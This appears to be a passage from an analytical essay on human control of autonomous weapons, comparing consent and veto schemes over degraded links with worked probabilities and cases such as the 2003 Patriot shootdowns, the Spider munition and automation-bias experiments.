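Burak Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher in Washington, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that it is dangerous for one good contact to restore a drone's full authority. He uses "permission state" to mean the set of actions a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input, and his rule for changing it is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

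His example is a loitering munition operating within limits a commander has approved. Its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys spoil its view. It correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the munition gets one clean position update or tracks a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that single improvement restores full permission, although most of the evidence is still bad.

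Oktenli wants permission to be harder to regain than to lose, so that it doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. Any failure of a mandatory condition would remove permission at once. To get it back, the weapon would need good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some mixture of these. Thermostats use a similar gap, called hysteresis. A thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because switching at exactly 20 would make it click back and forth all day.

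The gap matters more for a weapon than for a thermostat because an enemy can control the evidence the weapon receives. Suppose a drone regains its authority after one second of clean tracking. An enemy jams it while real launchers cross open ground, then stops for five seconds when the only thing in view is a decoy beside a village. The drone regains its authority at the moment the enemy chose. If it needed 30 seconds of clean tracking, the five-second pause would not restore its authority. Oktenli adds that pulsed jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

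He sets out the process in four parts:

- **Evidence for each action.** Designers state in advance what has to be true before the weapon may navigate, nominate a target, track it or attack it. This can include the age of the data, the state of the sensors, the target's identity and the operator's status. Lawyers and commanders review the list before the weapon enters service.
- **Separate rules for loss and recovery.** A failure takes effect immediately, and recovery takes time. One clean frame should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted evidence.
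- **Permission tied to its evidence.** If the sensor picture, the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the attack, the old permission no longer counts.
- **Attacks on the recovery rule in testing.** Testers jam and deceive the weapon and plot its permission over time, to see whether it shrinks when it should and whether pulses can make it return too early.

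The third part goes further than the fingerprint in a stored approval, which ties the permission to the picture an officer saw. Under Oktenli's rule, the permission would also lapse if the drone lost the vehicle behind a building and then picked up what might be a different one. But if every change in the sensor picture ended the permission, the weapon could never attack, because each new frame differs from the last. His article leaves designers to decide which changes matter.

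Oktenli believes existing policy already contains most of what he wants. The directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, and he cites a newer Pentagon testing manual that covers electronic attack and degraded states. He thinks the policy still lacks a requirement to record the permission itself during a test. He offers no trial or simulation, only reasoning, which is sound about the danger of instant recovery. Gallego raised a related worry in the June 2026 letter, asking how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation designed to make autonomous weapons hit friendly forces or civilians.

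Slow recovery costs time on patrol. If a drone needs r successful contacts in a row to regain its authority, and each succeeds with probability p, the average number of contacts it has to wait for is:

N = (1 − p^r) / (p^r (1 − p))

If a drone attempts contact every five minutes and each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, a drone that needs one success to recover waits about 7 minutes on average. One that needs two in a row waits 17 minutes, and one that needs three waits 32, which is more than a quarter of a two-hour patrol. Oktenli declines to set a universal figure because a short-range air defence weapon under mass attack needs to recover faster than a munition circling near civilians.

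Once a drone's authority has run out, having a person renew it may be better than restoring it after a run of successful contacts. Jamming can block or delay a signed renewal, but it can't produce one. If the commander has to look at a new snapshot before signing, the enemy can still influence when the drone regains its authority, but a person will have seen what the drone is about to act on.

### Whether jamming creates a sanctuary

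Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows that jamming removes a weapon's permission will jam all the time and be safe. Positive control had the same weakness on a larger scale, since the bombers would have turned back if an enemy had silenced every American transmitter. SAC kept that default and added more ways to send the order to proceed. That suited a force with a general in an airborne command post, but would be expensive for cheap drones.

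Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and links, and that leaving the weapon with full authority does nothing to defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He also proposes planning, before the mission, a minimum set of useful functions for a weapon that may no longer attack. It could still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or move to a set area. The weapon could keep authority to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh outside confirmation for others.

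The first reply is fair but incomplete, because jamming a link is different from blinding a camera. A drone that has lost only its radio may still detect a tank as well as before, but no one can call it off. By Oktenli's own principle, the drone should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so whether it may still attack the tank depends on whether its designers counted a commander's continuing consent as evidence. CODE's designers apparently did not, at least for the tests at Yuma, where the aircraft kept engaging targets after the testers cut their communications.

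The planned minimum makes a sanctuary less valuable without removing it. A drone that follows a launcher through the jamming can report its position later, and another weapon can attack the launcher if it is still there. The exception for targets that several sensors identify the same way removes part of the sanctuary, but only by allowing attacks that nobody can stop. That might be acceptable against a warship far out at sea, but much less acceptable against a truck on a public road.

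Slow recovery also makes the objection stronger than Oktenli allows. If a drone needs 30 seconds of clean evidence to regain its authority, an enemy can prevent that with a one-second jamming pulse every 30 seconds, which leaves only 29 clean seconds each time. The jammer is silent for 97 per cent of the time. With instant recovery, the same pulses would deprive the drone of its authority for only one second in every 30. A designer could tolerate short interruptions, for instance by requiring 25 clean seconds out of the last 30, but the enemy could then corrupt the evidence for up to five seconds without resetting the count.

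## Attacks that go ahead unless a person objects

If a weapon depends on renewed permission, an enemy can stop it by jamming its link. Under a veto scheme, jamming can let an attack go ahead by blocking the message that would have stopped it.

The veto suits very low-bandwidth links because the operator has to send so little. Suppose an operator would reject two of 20 nominations. With 20-byte messages on an acoustic link of 100 bits per second, sending 18 approvals under a consent scheme takes 29 seconds, while sending two stop messages under a veto scheme takes about three. A general stop order is simpler still, because it names no target and the weapons don't have to report what they have found. A commander who learns that friendly troops have entered the area can broadcast it repeatedly to every weapon there. The order still needs authentication, or an enemy could forge it and switch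 off every weapon.

Letting attacks go ahead unless a person objects reduces only the messages the operator has to send. To have a good reason to stop a particular attack, the operator still needs to see what the weapon has found, and a snapshot takes as long to send as it does when each attack needs the operator's consent.

Engineers have distinguished the two schemes since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, ranked ten levels of automation. At the fifth level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the person stops it in time. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, cite the ranking to show that no clear line divides automated from autonomous machines. But the step from the fifth level to the sixth is sharp, because at the sixth the computer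 acts even if the person does nothing.

### From the notice to the point of no return

For a veto to work, the weapon's notice of the attack must reach the operator, who must see it, doubt it and decide to stop the attack. The stop message must then reach the weapon before the point of no return, the last moment when it can turn away. Suppose the drone over the road starts its one-minute flight to the target at once and can turn away until two seconds before impact. The link carries 4 kilobits per second with one second of latency each way.

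1. At second 0 the drone turns towards the target and starts sending a 10-kilobyte snapshot.
2. At second 21 the snapshot finishes arriving.
3. At second 26 the operator, who was busy with another drone, opens it.
4. At second 57 the operator has the last chance to send a stop message.
5. At second 58 the drone passes the point of no return, and at second 60 it hits.

The operator has 31 seconds to question the attack and decide whether to object. This falls to 18 seconds on a link of 2.4 kilobits per second. Sending only a 20-byte label would leave 51 seconds, but the operator would have no picture to judge by.

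If any of the five steps fails, the attack goes ahead. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

The veto scheme takes 60 seconds from snapshot to impact. The consent scheme in the opening example took 97 because the drone waited for approval before flying in. A drone under a consent scheme could also fly in while the operator studies the picture, and turn away at second 58 if no approval had come. The two schemes would then take the same time and use the same snapshot, and would differ only in what the drone does if it has received nothing by second 58.

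### One link under both schemes

Suppose the link is up 60 per cent of the time, and when it is up, the operator's answer arrives in time in 80 per cent of cases. An answer therefore gets through for 48 per cent of nominations (0.6 × 0.8). The operator rejects 70 per cent of wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of right ones. If a is the chance that an answer arrives in time and r is the chance that the operator rejects the target, the chances of an attack are:

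Veto: 1 − a × r

Consent: a × (1 − r)

Under the veto scheme, the drone attacks 66 per cent of wrong targets (1 − 0.48 × 0.7) and 98 per cent of right ones. Under the consent scheme, it attacks 14 per cent of wrong targets (0.48 × 0.3) and 46 per cent of right ones.

The two formulas always differ by 1 − a, the chance that no answer arrives. Here the difference is 52 percentage points for both right and wrong targets. The table shows what happens as the link gets worse.

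| Chance that an answer arrives in time | Veto: wrong targets attacked | Veto: right targets attacked | Consent: wrong targets attacked | Consent: right targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| 80% | 44% | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| 48% | 66% | 98% | 14% | 46% |
| 20% | 86% | 99% | 6% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a perfect link, the schemes give identical results. With no link, the veto scheme becomes full autonomy and the consent scheme never attacks.

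If the software makes 100 nominations and 90 are right, the veto scheme with the 48 per cent link produces about 94 attacks, of which 7 per cent hit a wrong target. The consent scheme produces about 42 attacks, of which 3.4 per cent hit a wrong target. As the link gets worse, the consent scheme's error rate stays at 3.4 per cent, because lost answers remove right and wrong targets in the same proportion. The veto scheme's error rate rises towards the software's own 10 per cent.

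Choosing the veto therefore adds about 47 attacks on right targets and five on wrong ones. A commander might accept nine right attacks for each wrong one if the wrong one hits an empty decoy, but not if it hits a bus. If only half the nominations were right, the veto would add 26 attacks on right targets and 26 on wrong ones.

These results assume that the drone gets one try at each target, that the operator judges equally well under both schemes, and that the link fails as often for right targets as for wrong ones. The last assumption is doubtful, because an enemy is likely to jam hardest around its real launchers. If it does, the consent scheme would lose more right targets than the table shows, and the silent attacks under the veto would be right more often.

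A designer could also combine the two defaults, so that the drone attacks only if equipment at headquarters confirms that the notice arrived and no veto follows. If the link stays up once it has delivered the notice, the drone would attack 26 per cent of wrong targets and 58 per cent of right ones. This design prevents attacks that happen because the link is down, but not those caused by an operator who is slow or looking elsewhere.

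### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises it when in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how crews came to rely on the automatic mode.

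The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the Army built for nuclear war, in which almost any error would have been tolerable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that are harder to tell apart, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. The Army trusted it after the war. Hawley warned against that trust in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

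During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. This in effect required a person to consent to a launch, in addition to the existing veto.

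That arrangement led to the second loss. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

According to Hawley, the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An operator on a low-bandwidth link could easily make the same mistake, because they would have even less information about the weapon's settings. One byte in each notice would be enough to report the current mode and what the weapon will do if it receives no reply.

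An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had trusted the system as the Army trained them to. He also thinks people are generally poor at this kind of supervision, because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then understand a situation within seconds. He quotes a general who described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

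*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same shootdowns to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon leaves most testing until the design is too far along to change. Neither explanation involves a bad connection. In the terms of the worked example, Patriot's problem was the rejection rate, and a low-bandwidth link would have added a second problem.

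After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for permission and that the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how much the switch to requiring consent would have weakened missile defence.

### Spider and the tripwire

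The US Army made a similar switch with Spider, a network of munitions that it developed to replace anti-personnel landmines. A field has up to 63 control units, each with six small grenade launchers, and a soldier runs it from a rugged laptop. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*, when somebody touches a tripwire, the unit sends an encrypted signal to the soldier, who decides what to do. Spider originally also had a "battle override" mode, in which touching the wire fired the grenades. This mode gave the soldier less control than a veto would, because it left no time to object.

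The Army removed that option in 2008. *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, attributes the removal to congressional interest and budget decisions. The Army then paid for two years of research on making up for the loss, and the Pentagon changed Spider's casualty requirement to match what the weapon could do with a soldier firing every grenade.

The same office, DOT&E, later judged the soldier-operated version effective and lethal. Soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 cases, which is fair evidence that a consent scheme need not make a weapon useless. But the military had already adjusted the requirement, and the soldiers were within four kilometres of the munitions, so the result is weak evidence for how such a scheme would work over a link that fails half the time.

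A nomination from Spider can also contain very little information. The signal indicates only that something has moved a wire, which could be an enemy soldier, a child or a goat. Unless the operator can watch the ground in some other way, they approve the attack with even less information than a label such as "SA-12, 90 per cent" provides.

The Army distinguishes Spider from landmines, which it calls victim-activated. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the distinction only as long as a person stays in the loop and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards. Whether Spider fires by default when its operator doesn't respond therefore has a large effect on what kind of weapon it is. An unattended field would behave like a minefield with the override on, but would not launch its grenades with it off.

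### When an abort stops working

With many loitering munitions, the operator approves the target and can still call off the attack during the final dive. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists this abort function for the Israeli Harop, SkyStriker and Spike Firefly and the American Switchblade 300 and 600, among others. The catalogue is based on brochures, press releases and news reports, so it shows what manufacturers advertise but not how well the function works in combat.

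Few manufacturers publish a point of no return. Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, says the operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. The munition must receive the command by then, so the operator has to decide earlier. If the link adds a second of delay each way and the operator takes a second to react, the operator cannot abort in response to anything that comes into view in the last five seconds. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in that time. If the operator gets only 10-kilobyte snapshots at 4 kilobits per second, each takes 20 seconds to send, and the limit moves back to 25 seconds before impact, in which the same car covers nearly 280 metres.

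A person also needs a working link to abort an attack, while the attack itself may continue without one. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target even after losing their data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As with the Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target, nobody can then call off the attack. Designers could instead make the munition turn away when it loses the link, but then a small jammer beside the target would defeat the attack.

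An operator can't abort or redirect a munition that flies to fixed coordinates without a receiver. INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* notes that a data link is essential only for types that steer by camera. McFarland (2022) points out in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* that the law often tolerates this lack of control after launch, since nobody can steer some missiles in flight and armies leave mines unsupervised for long periods.

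The Harpy, the anti-radar munition that Scharre uses as his example of a weapon with nobody in the loop, has an advertised abort. If the target radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling. The enemy's radar crew controls this abort, which protects them if they act quickly but does nothing for civilians near a radar that stays on.

Watts and Bode quote the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, suggesting another way to cope with jamming. A future version would find targets by itself and need only a "brief burst of communication" for the operator to confirm one. This scheme would require the operator's consent and only a little bandwidth. But an operator who saw only that burst would have no view of the final approach, and so no reason to abort even if the weapon allowed it.

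Policy can determine whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack or attacks unless the operator objects. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in if something went wrong. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone could run under either scheme, and an outside observer could not tell which from the hardware.

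### Whether a short veto leaves room for doubt

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects outright the use of a human veto as the means of control. He sorts weapons into five levels of human control, adapted from research on supervising machines. At level 3 the program selects a target and a person must approve the attack, and at level 4 the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.

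Sharkey's argument starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking settles on one explanation, suppresses doubt and ignores evidence that isn't in view. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer glances around and sees a wolf attacking the man's goats. Deliberation could correct this, but it takes time and attention, and a short veto period allows little of either. Sharkey concludes that such a period leaves "no room for doubt or deliberation" and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion.

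The argument about time also applies to a short consent window, and Sharkey rejects level 3 too. The argument weakens as the window gets longer, since an officer with half an hour before the next relay could deliberate properly under either scheme.

His other argument, which applies only to the veto, is that letting attacks go ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. An operator who is unsure and does nothing prevents an attack under a consent scheme but allows it under a veto scheme. More time helps the operator resolve some doubts, but if any remain and the operator does nothing, the attack still goes ahead.

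The worked example left this out by assuming that the operator rejects the same targets under both schemes. Suppose the operator would reject 70 per cent of wrong targets under a consent scheme: 40 per cent that are clearly wrong and 30 per cent that are only doubtful. If the operator vetoes only the clear cases under a veto scheme, the drone attacks 81 per cent of wrong targets (1 − 0.48 × 0.4) instead of 66 per cent. The split is invented, but any hesitation to veto doubtful targets makes the veto scheme worse than the table shows.

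Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto, but in the F-18 case the launch followed a person's order, and the cause was confusion about the system's mode. The case supports his general worry about supervising fast machines better than his claim about veto windows.

### The case for a veto in fast defence

Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but thinks some situations require it. His main example is a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles at once that a crew approving each shot could not keep up. Suppose 20 missiles are a minute away and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. Under a consent scheme, the operator approves six shots and the system never fires at the other 14 missiles. Under a veto scheme, the system fires at all 20, and the operator can still check six and stop any mistaken shots among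 them.

Holding fire when the operator doesn't answer does more harm here than in the worked example, because the missile then hits the people the system is defending. A wrong attack is also less likely, since few civilian objects fall from space at several times the speed of sound. But Hawley's approval depends on that setting. Safeguard's designers could accept a nearly autonomous system because it operated at the edge of space, while Patriot's crews had friendly aircraft in the same sky. A munition looking for vehicles on a public road is closer to Patriot's situation, and it can usually circle while it waits for an answer.

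Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules for deciding how much human control the law should require. Under these rules, the required level would be one of Sharkey's, slightly modified, and would depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it carries out its task.

The U.S. Department of Defense already makes a rough distinction of this kind. Its 2023 directive normally requires senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts certain ones that an operator supervises. To qualify, a weapon must defend bases or vehicles with people in them against urgent or saturation attacks, or protect deployed drones, and it may choose targets itself only if they are objects, not people.

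The exemption for bases also covers networked defence, where the weapon is not at the base it protects. The supervisor may then depend on a link to the launcher, as a drone's operator does, and be unable to switch it off by hand. The exemption does not specify what the launcher must do if that link fails. If it stops firing, the people at the base lose their protection, and if it continues, nobody can stop it from firing at a friendly aircraft.

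## How well people check targets that a machine proposes

Consent and veto schemes both depend on the operator noticing when a nomination is wrong. How often the operator notices depends on what the link delivers and how much time and attention the operator has for each picture.

### When the operator is slower than the link

CODE's 50-kilobit-per-second link can deliver 25 snapshots of 15 kilobytes a minute, but an operator who spends 20 seconds on each can judge only three. At 2.4 kilobits per second, the link delivers just over one a minute, so it limits how many the operator can judge.

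Suppose several drones together propose five targets a minute over the faster link. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target checks three a minute, so the queue grows by two a minute. After ten minutes, 20 snapshots are waiting, and the operator won't open the newest for nearly seven minutes. To keep up, the operator would have to spend only 12 seconds on each target.

Waits build up even when the operator can keep pace on average, because nominations come in bunches. If they arrive at random and each takes S seconds to judge, the average wait before the operator opens a snapshot is:

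W = uS / (2(1 − u))

Here u is the share of the time that the operator is busy. With S at 20 seconds:

| Nominations per minute | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 2.1 | 70% | 23 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 90 seconds |
| 2.85 | 95% | 190 seconds |

At 2.7 nominations a minute, the vehicle in the opening example would drive 900 metres while its picture waited on the screen. An operator can shorten the queue only by looking at each picture for less time, so frequent nominations put pressure on them to approve targets without checking them.

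### Redirecting a Tomahawk in flight

While the US Navy was designing the version of the Tomahawk missile that controllers can redirect in flight, the engineers Cummings and Guerlain tested how much its software should advise controllers. A controller who learns of a new target has to choose which of many missiles to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they compared controllers who saw only the data with controllers who also saw the computer's recommendation.

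The subjects were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each worked through two scenarios on paper, with a table that listed the missiles and targets and the minutes left to redirect each missile. In one scenario, the table also had shaded circles that ranked the candidate missiles by how well they fitted the new target. Half of the students had intelligence in their briefing that the computer's formula couldn't take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

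The students decided faster with the ranking, but they didn't choose correctly more often overall. Those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 experiments). They also took no longer to decide when the recommendation was wrong, which suggests that many of them didn't stop to consider the conflict between the intelligence and the ranking.

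The evidence is limited because the subjects were students working on paper, and they chose a missile rather than judging whether the target was lawful. Cummings and Guerlain also say that the accuracy result doesn't establish cause and effect. But the students knew something the computer didn't, which is the situation in which a person ought to be most useful. An operator who receives "SA-12, 90 per cent" and knows that friendly troops are in the area is in the same position.

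In response, the designers removed the recommendation from their next prototype. Its software would list the missiles that could reach the target and leave the choice to the controller. Cummings and Guerlain based their reasoning on a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from the first alert, through observing and weighing the options, to carrying out the choice. Software that goes straight from the alert to a recommendation skips steps, and the person misses what they would have learned from them. A nomination from a drone skips most of the ladder, because the operator sees neither the ground the drone searched nor the objects it rejected.

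Cummings and Guerlain also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, displays should show current conditions and not tell the pilot what to do. Weapon designers can follow that recommendation only in part. The weapon could send an object's picture, position and speed without a label, but the operator would still know that the software had picked it out as a target.

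The same two engineers later ran a computer simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel had to redirect 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their situational awareness and their performance on three separate measures fell significantly. Performance dropped markedly once a person was busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If that threshold holds for judging snapshots at 20 seconds each, an operator can handle about two nominations a minute, which a link of just over 4 kilobits per second can deliver.

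### Consent and veto with several drones

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews simulations in which one person supervised several drones or missiles. In one of these, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had subjects control up to four simulated drones. Subjects who had to approve the software's proposals (consent) performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more than subjects who could only reject a proposal within a set time (veto). Approving proposals also worked better than controlling the drones by hand.

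That result supports consent for a small number of drones and a reasonable workload. It is weaker evidence for consent in general, because each approval adds to the operator's workload. Cummings and colleagues note that performance under consent can fall sharply as workload rises. In a separate study they cite, a veto scheme improved operators' scheduling of several drones, but the operators with the veto also showed signs of automation bias.

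A consent scheme can also turn into almost a veto scheme without any change in the software. Dunlap (2006), another of the reviewed studies, tested operators with four, six and eight simulated combat drones. The software proposed plans, including which drone should attack which target, and the operator could accept, reject or replace each one. Most of the proposals were good, and the operators came to accept them automatically. They still pressed a button before every attack, but had largely stopped deciding whether to attack. At the higher levels of automation, the drones then destroyed more objects that weren't targets. The designers settled on four drones for each operator.

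Cummings and colleagues describe the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as cases of automation bias, and say that crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice. Hawley's account supports that reading better for the British Tornado than for the American F-18, where confusion over the system's mode led to the launch. A 10-kilobyte snapshot takes 20 seconds to arrive over a 4-kilobit-per-second link, so a 15-second veto period would end before the operator had the full image.

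In the reviewed studies, operators managed four or five drones when they had to approve the software's plans and still gave some attention to navigation. One group of researchers put the limit at eight for munitions that search a wide area and divide the work among themselves. For Tomahawks, which steer themselves and don't come back, the limit was 12. The researchers mostly had experts judge whether the operators' performance was acceptable, so these limits measure how many vehicles a person can keep busy and leave out how many wrong targets that person would approve.

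Even as limits on workload they may be too high. A simple model divides the time that a drone can be left alone, N, by the time that each interaction takes, I, and adds one for the drone that the operator is dealing with:

Number of drones = N / I + 1

If each drone can fly for five minutes between 20-second interactions, one operator can run 16. But drones also wait in a queue or because the operator has lost track of them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) adds these waiting times to the model, and the predicted number falls by up to 67 per cent, which would bring 16 drones down to about five. Most of the waiting comes from operators losing track. Even in a highly automated veto scheme, which should remove most of the queue, losing track alone cuts the predicted number by 36 per cent, from 16 to about ten. Intermittent contact is likely to make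 this problem worse, since the operator has to remember or reconstruct what each drone was doing whenever it reappears.

### Experiments with delay and low bandwidth

None of those simulations was designed to test a poor link. Two experiments with swarms of simulated robots were, but their subjects steered the robots and did not judge targets.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 robots around a square 100 metres wide to find 40 coloured targets. Each person did the task without delay, with a delay of ten seconds each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions 20 seconds ahead. Participants found an average of 19.9 targets without delay and 16.7 with it, a drop of 16 per cent. With the predictive display they found 18.9, not significantly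 different from the average without delay.

The delay also made people give fewer commands, about 18 per trial instead of 28. One benefit was that the swarm held together better, because the robots needed time to agree on a direction after each change of heading, and operators who were waiting for updates left them alone long enough to do so. A commander who gives broad orders to a group of drones could probably tolerate similar delays.

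Approving an attack is different, because the commander needs to predict the scene around the target. The predictive display worked because the robots moved at a constant half a metre per second and the computer knew their headings. The same method can predict the path of a truck on a straight road for 20 seconds, but it can't predict that somebody will come out of a house.

In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues varied the bandwidth. Their 25 participants steered 30 robots to find six targets and match each one to a region on a map. In the high-bandwidth trials, every robot reported its position twice a second. In the low-bandwidth trials, only one robot at a time could report, and the screen showed the last 21 reports. In the medium-bandwidth trials, the robots shared their data with one another and sent the operator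 a summary. The screen showed an ellipse for the swarm's position and spread, a figure for how far the robots' headings differed, and the percentage of robots that could sense each target.

People did as well with the summary as with the full data. At the lowest bandwidth they did worse, gave fewer commands and kept the swarm less well connected, most likely because they had to wait for enough reports to see what the swarm was doing.

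The result is encouraging for CODE's approach, in which the aircraft compare what they have seen before sending anything to the commander. But the summary worked because the researchers knew beforehand that the operator would need the swarm's position, its agreement on direction and its nearness to a target. An average also hides outliers. If 29 robots head north and one heads south, the ellipse and the spread barely change, which is fine for steering a swarm. In a decision to attack, the outlier may be the reason not to, such as when one aircraft out of six has a camera image showing children behind the launcher.

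### How civilians and cadets respond to advice

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. An operator checking a snapshot can make either error, by accepting a farm vehicle as a launcher or by assuming that nobody is nearby because the software marked nobody. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

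Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Respondents first tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. The effect of the description is awkward for weapons, because a military will normally field a system only after telling its operators that it has passed its tests.

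Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the military here because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no apparent reason to do the task differently from civilians. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report giving the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI help, but say they can't prove it.

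The comparison has limits. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered, earning a small bonus in their course marks. The public sample came from the earlier nine-country survey, whose results appeared in June 2023, so the cadets answered about two years or more after the public did. Many people became familiar with AI in between, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that familiarity changes how much people rely on it. Some of the difference may therefore come from the date and not from West Point. Both groups also worked for only a few minutes with nothing at stake, whereas an operator may be several hours into a shift.

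Training also has to counter the effect of reliable software on the people who check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make significantly more automation errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An operator whose nomination system is right 99 times in 100 gets very little practice at rejecting its proposals.

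Distrust of a machine's identification can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. More bandwidth would not have helped, because the crew were directly connected to a good sensor and already had the right answer from it.

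The respondents in these surveys gave an answer before they saw any advice. Over a low-bandwidth link, an operator would normally see the advice first, because a 20-byte label arrives almost at once. At 4 kilobits per second, the operator would look at "SA-12, 90 per cent" for 20 seconds while a 10-kilobyte picture loaded. The surveys may understate the bias that results, since the operator would have no earlier answer to defend. As a safeguard, headquarters could hold back the label until the operator has entered what they see in the picture. This would use no extra bandwidth, add only a few seconds, and leave a record of how often the operator and the machine disagree.

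### What a person adds to the machine's accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how much a checker is worth. Let w be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the share of the wrong ones that the operator catches, and a the share of the right ones that the operator approves. The share of attacks that hit a wrong target is then:

E = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)a)

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the operator approves 95 per cent of the right ones and catches half of the wrong ones. On average, 90.5 attacks go ahead and five of them hit a wrong target. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

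That assumes that the operator's mistakes have little to do with the machine's. If the drone's software mistook an inflatable decoy for a launcher because it looks like one, a picture of the decoy will probably fool the operator too. If the operator catches only a tenth of the wrong nominations, nine wrong attacks remain and the error rate is 9.5 per cent. The check has then barely reduced the errors, and it has also prevented four or five right attacks.

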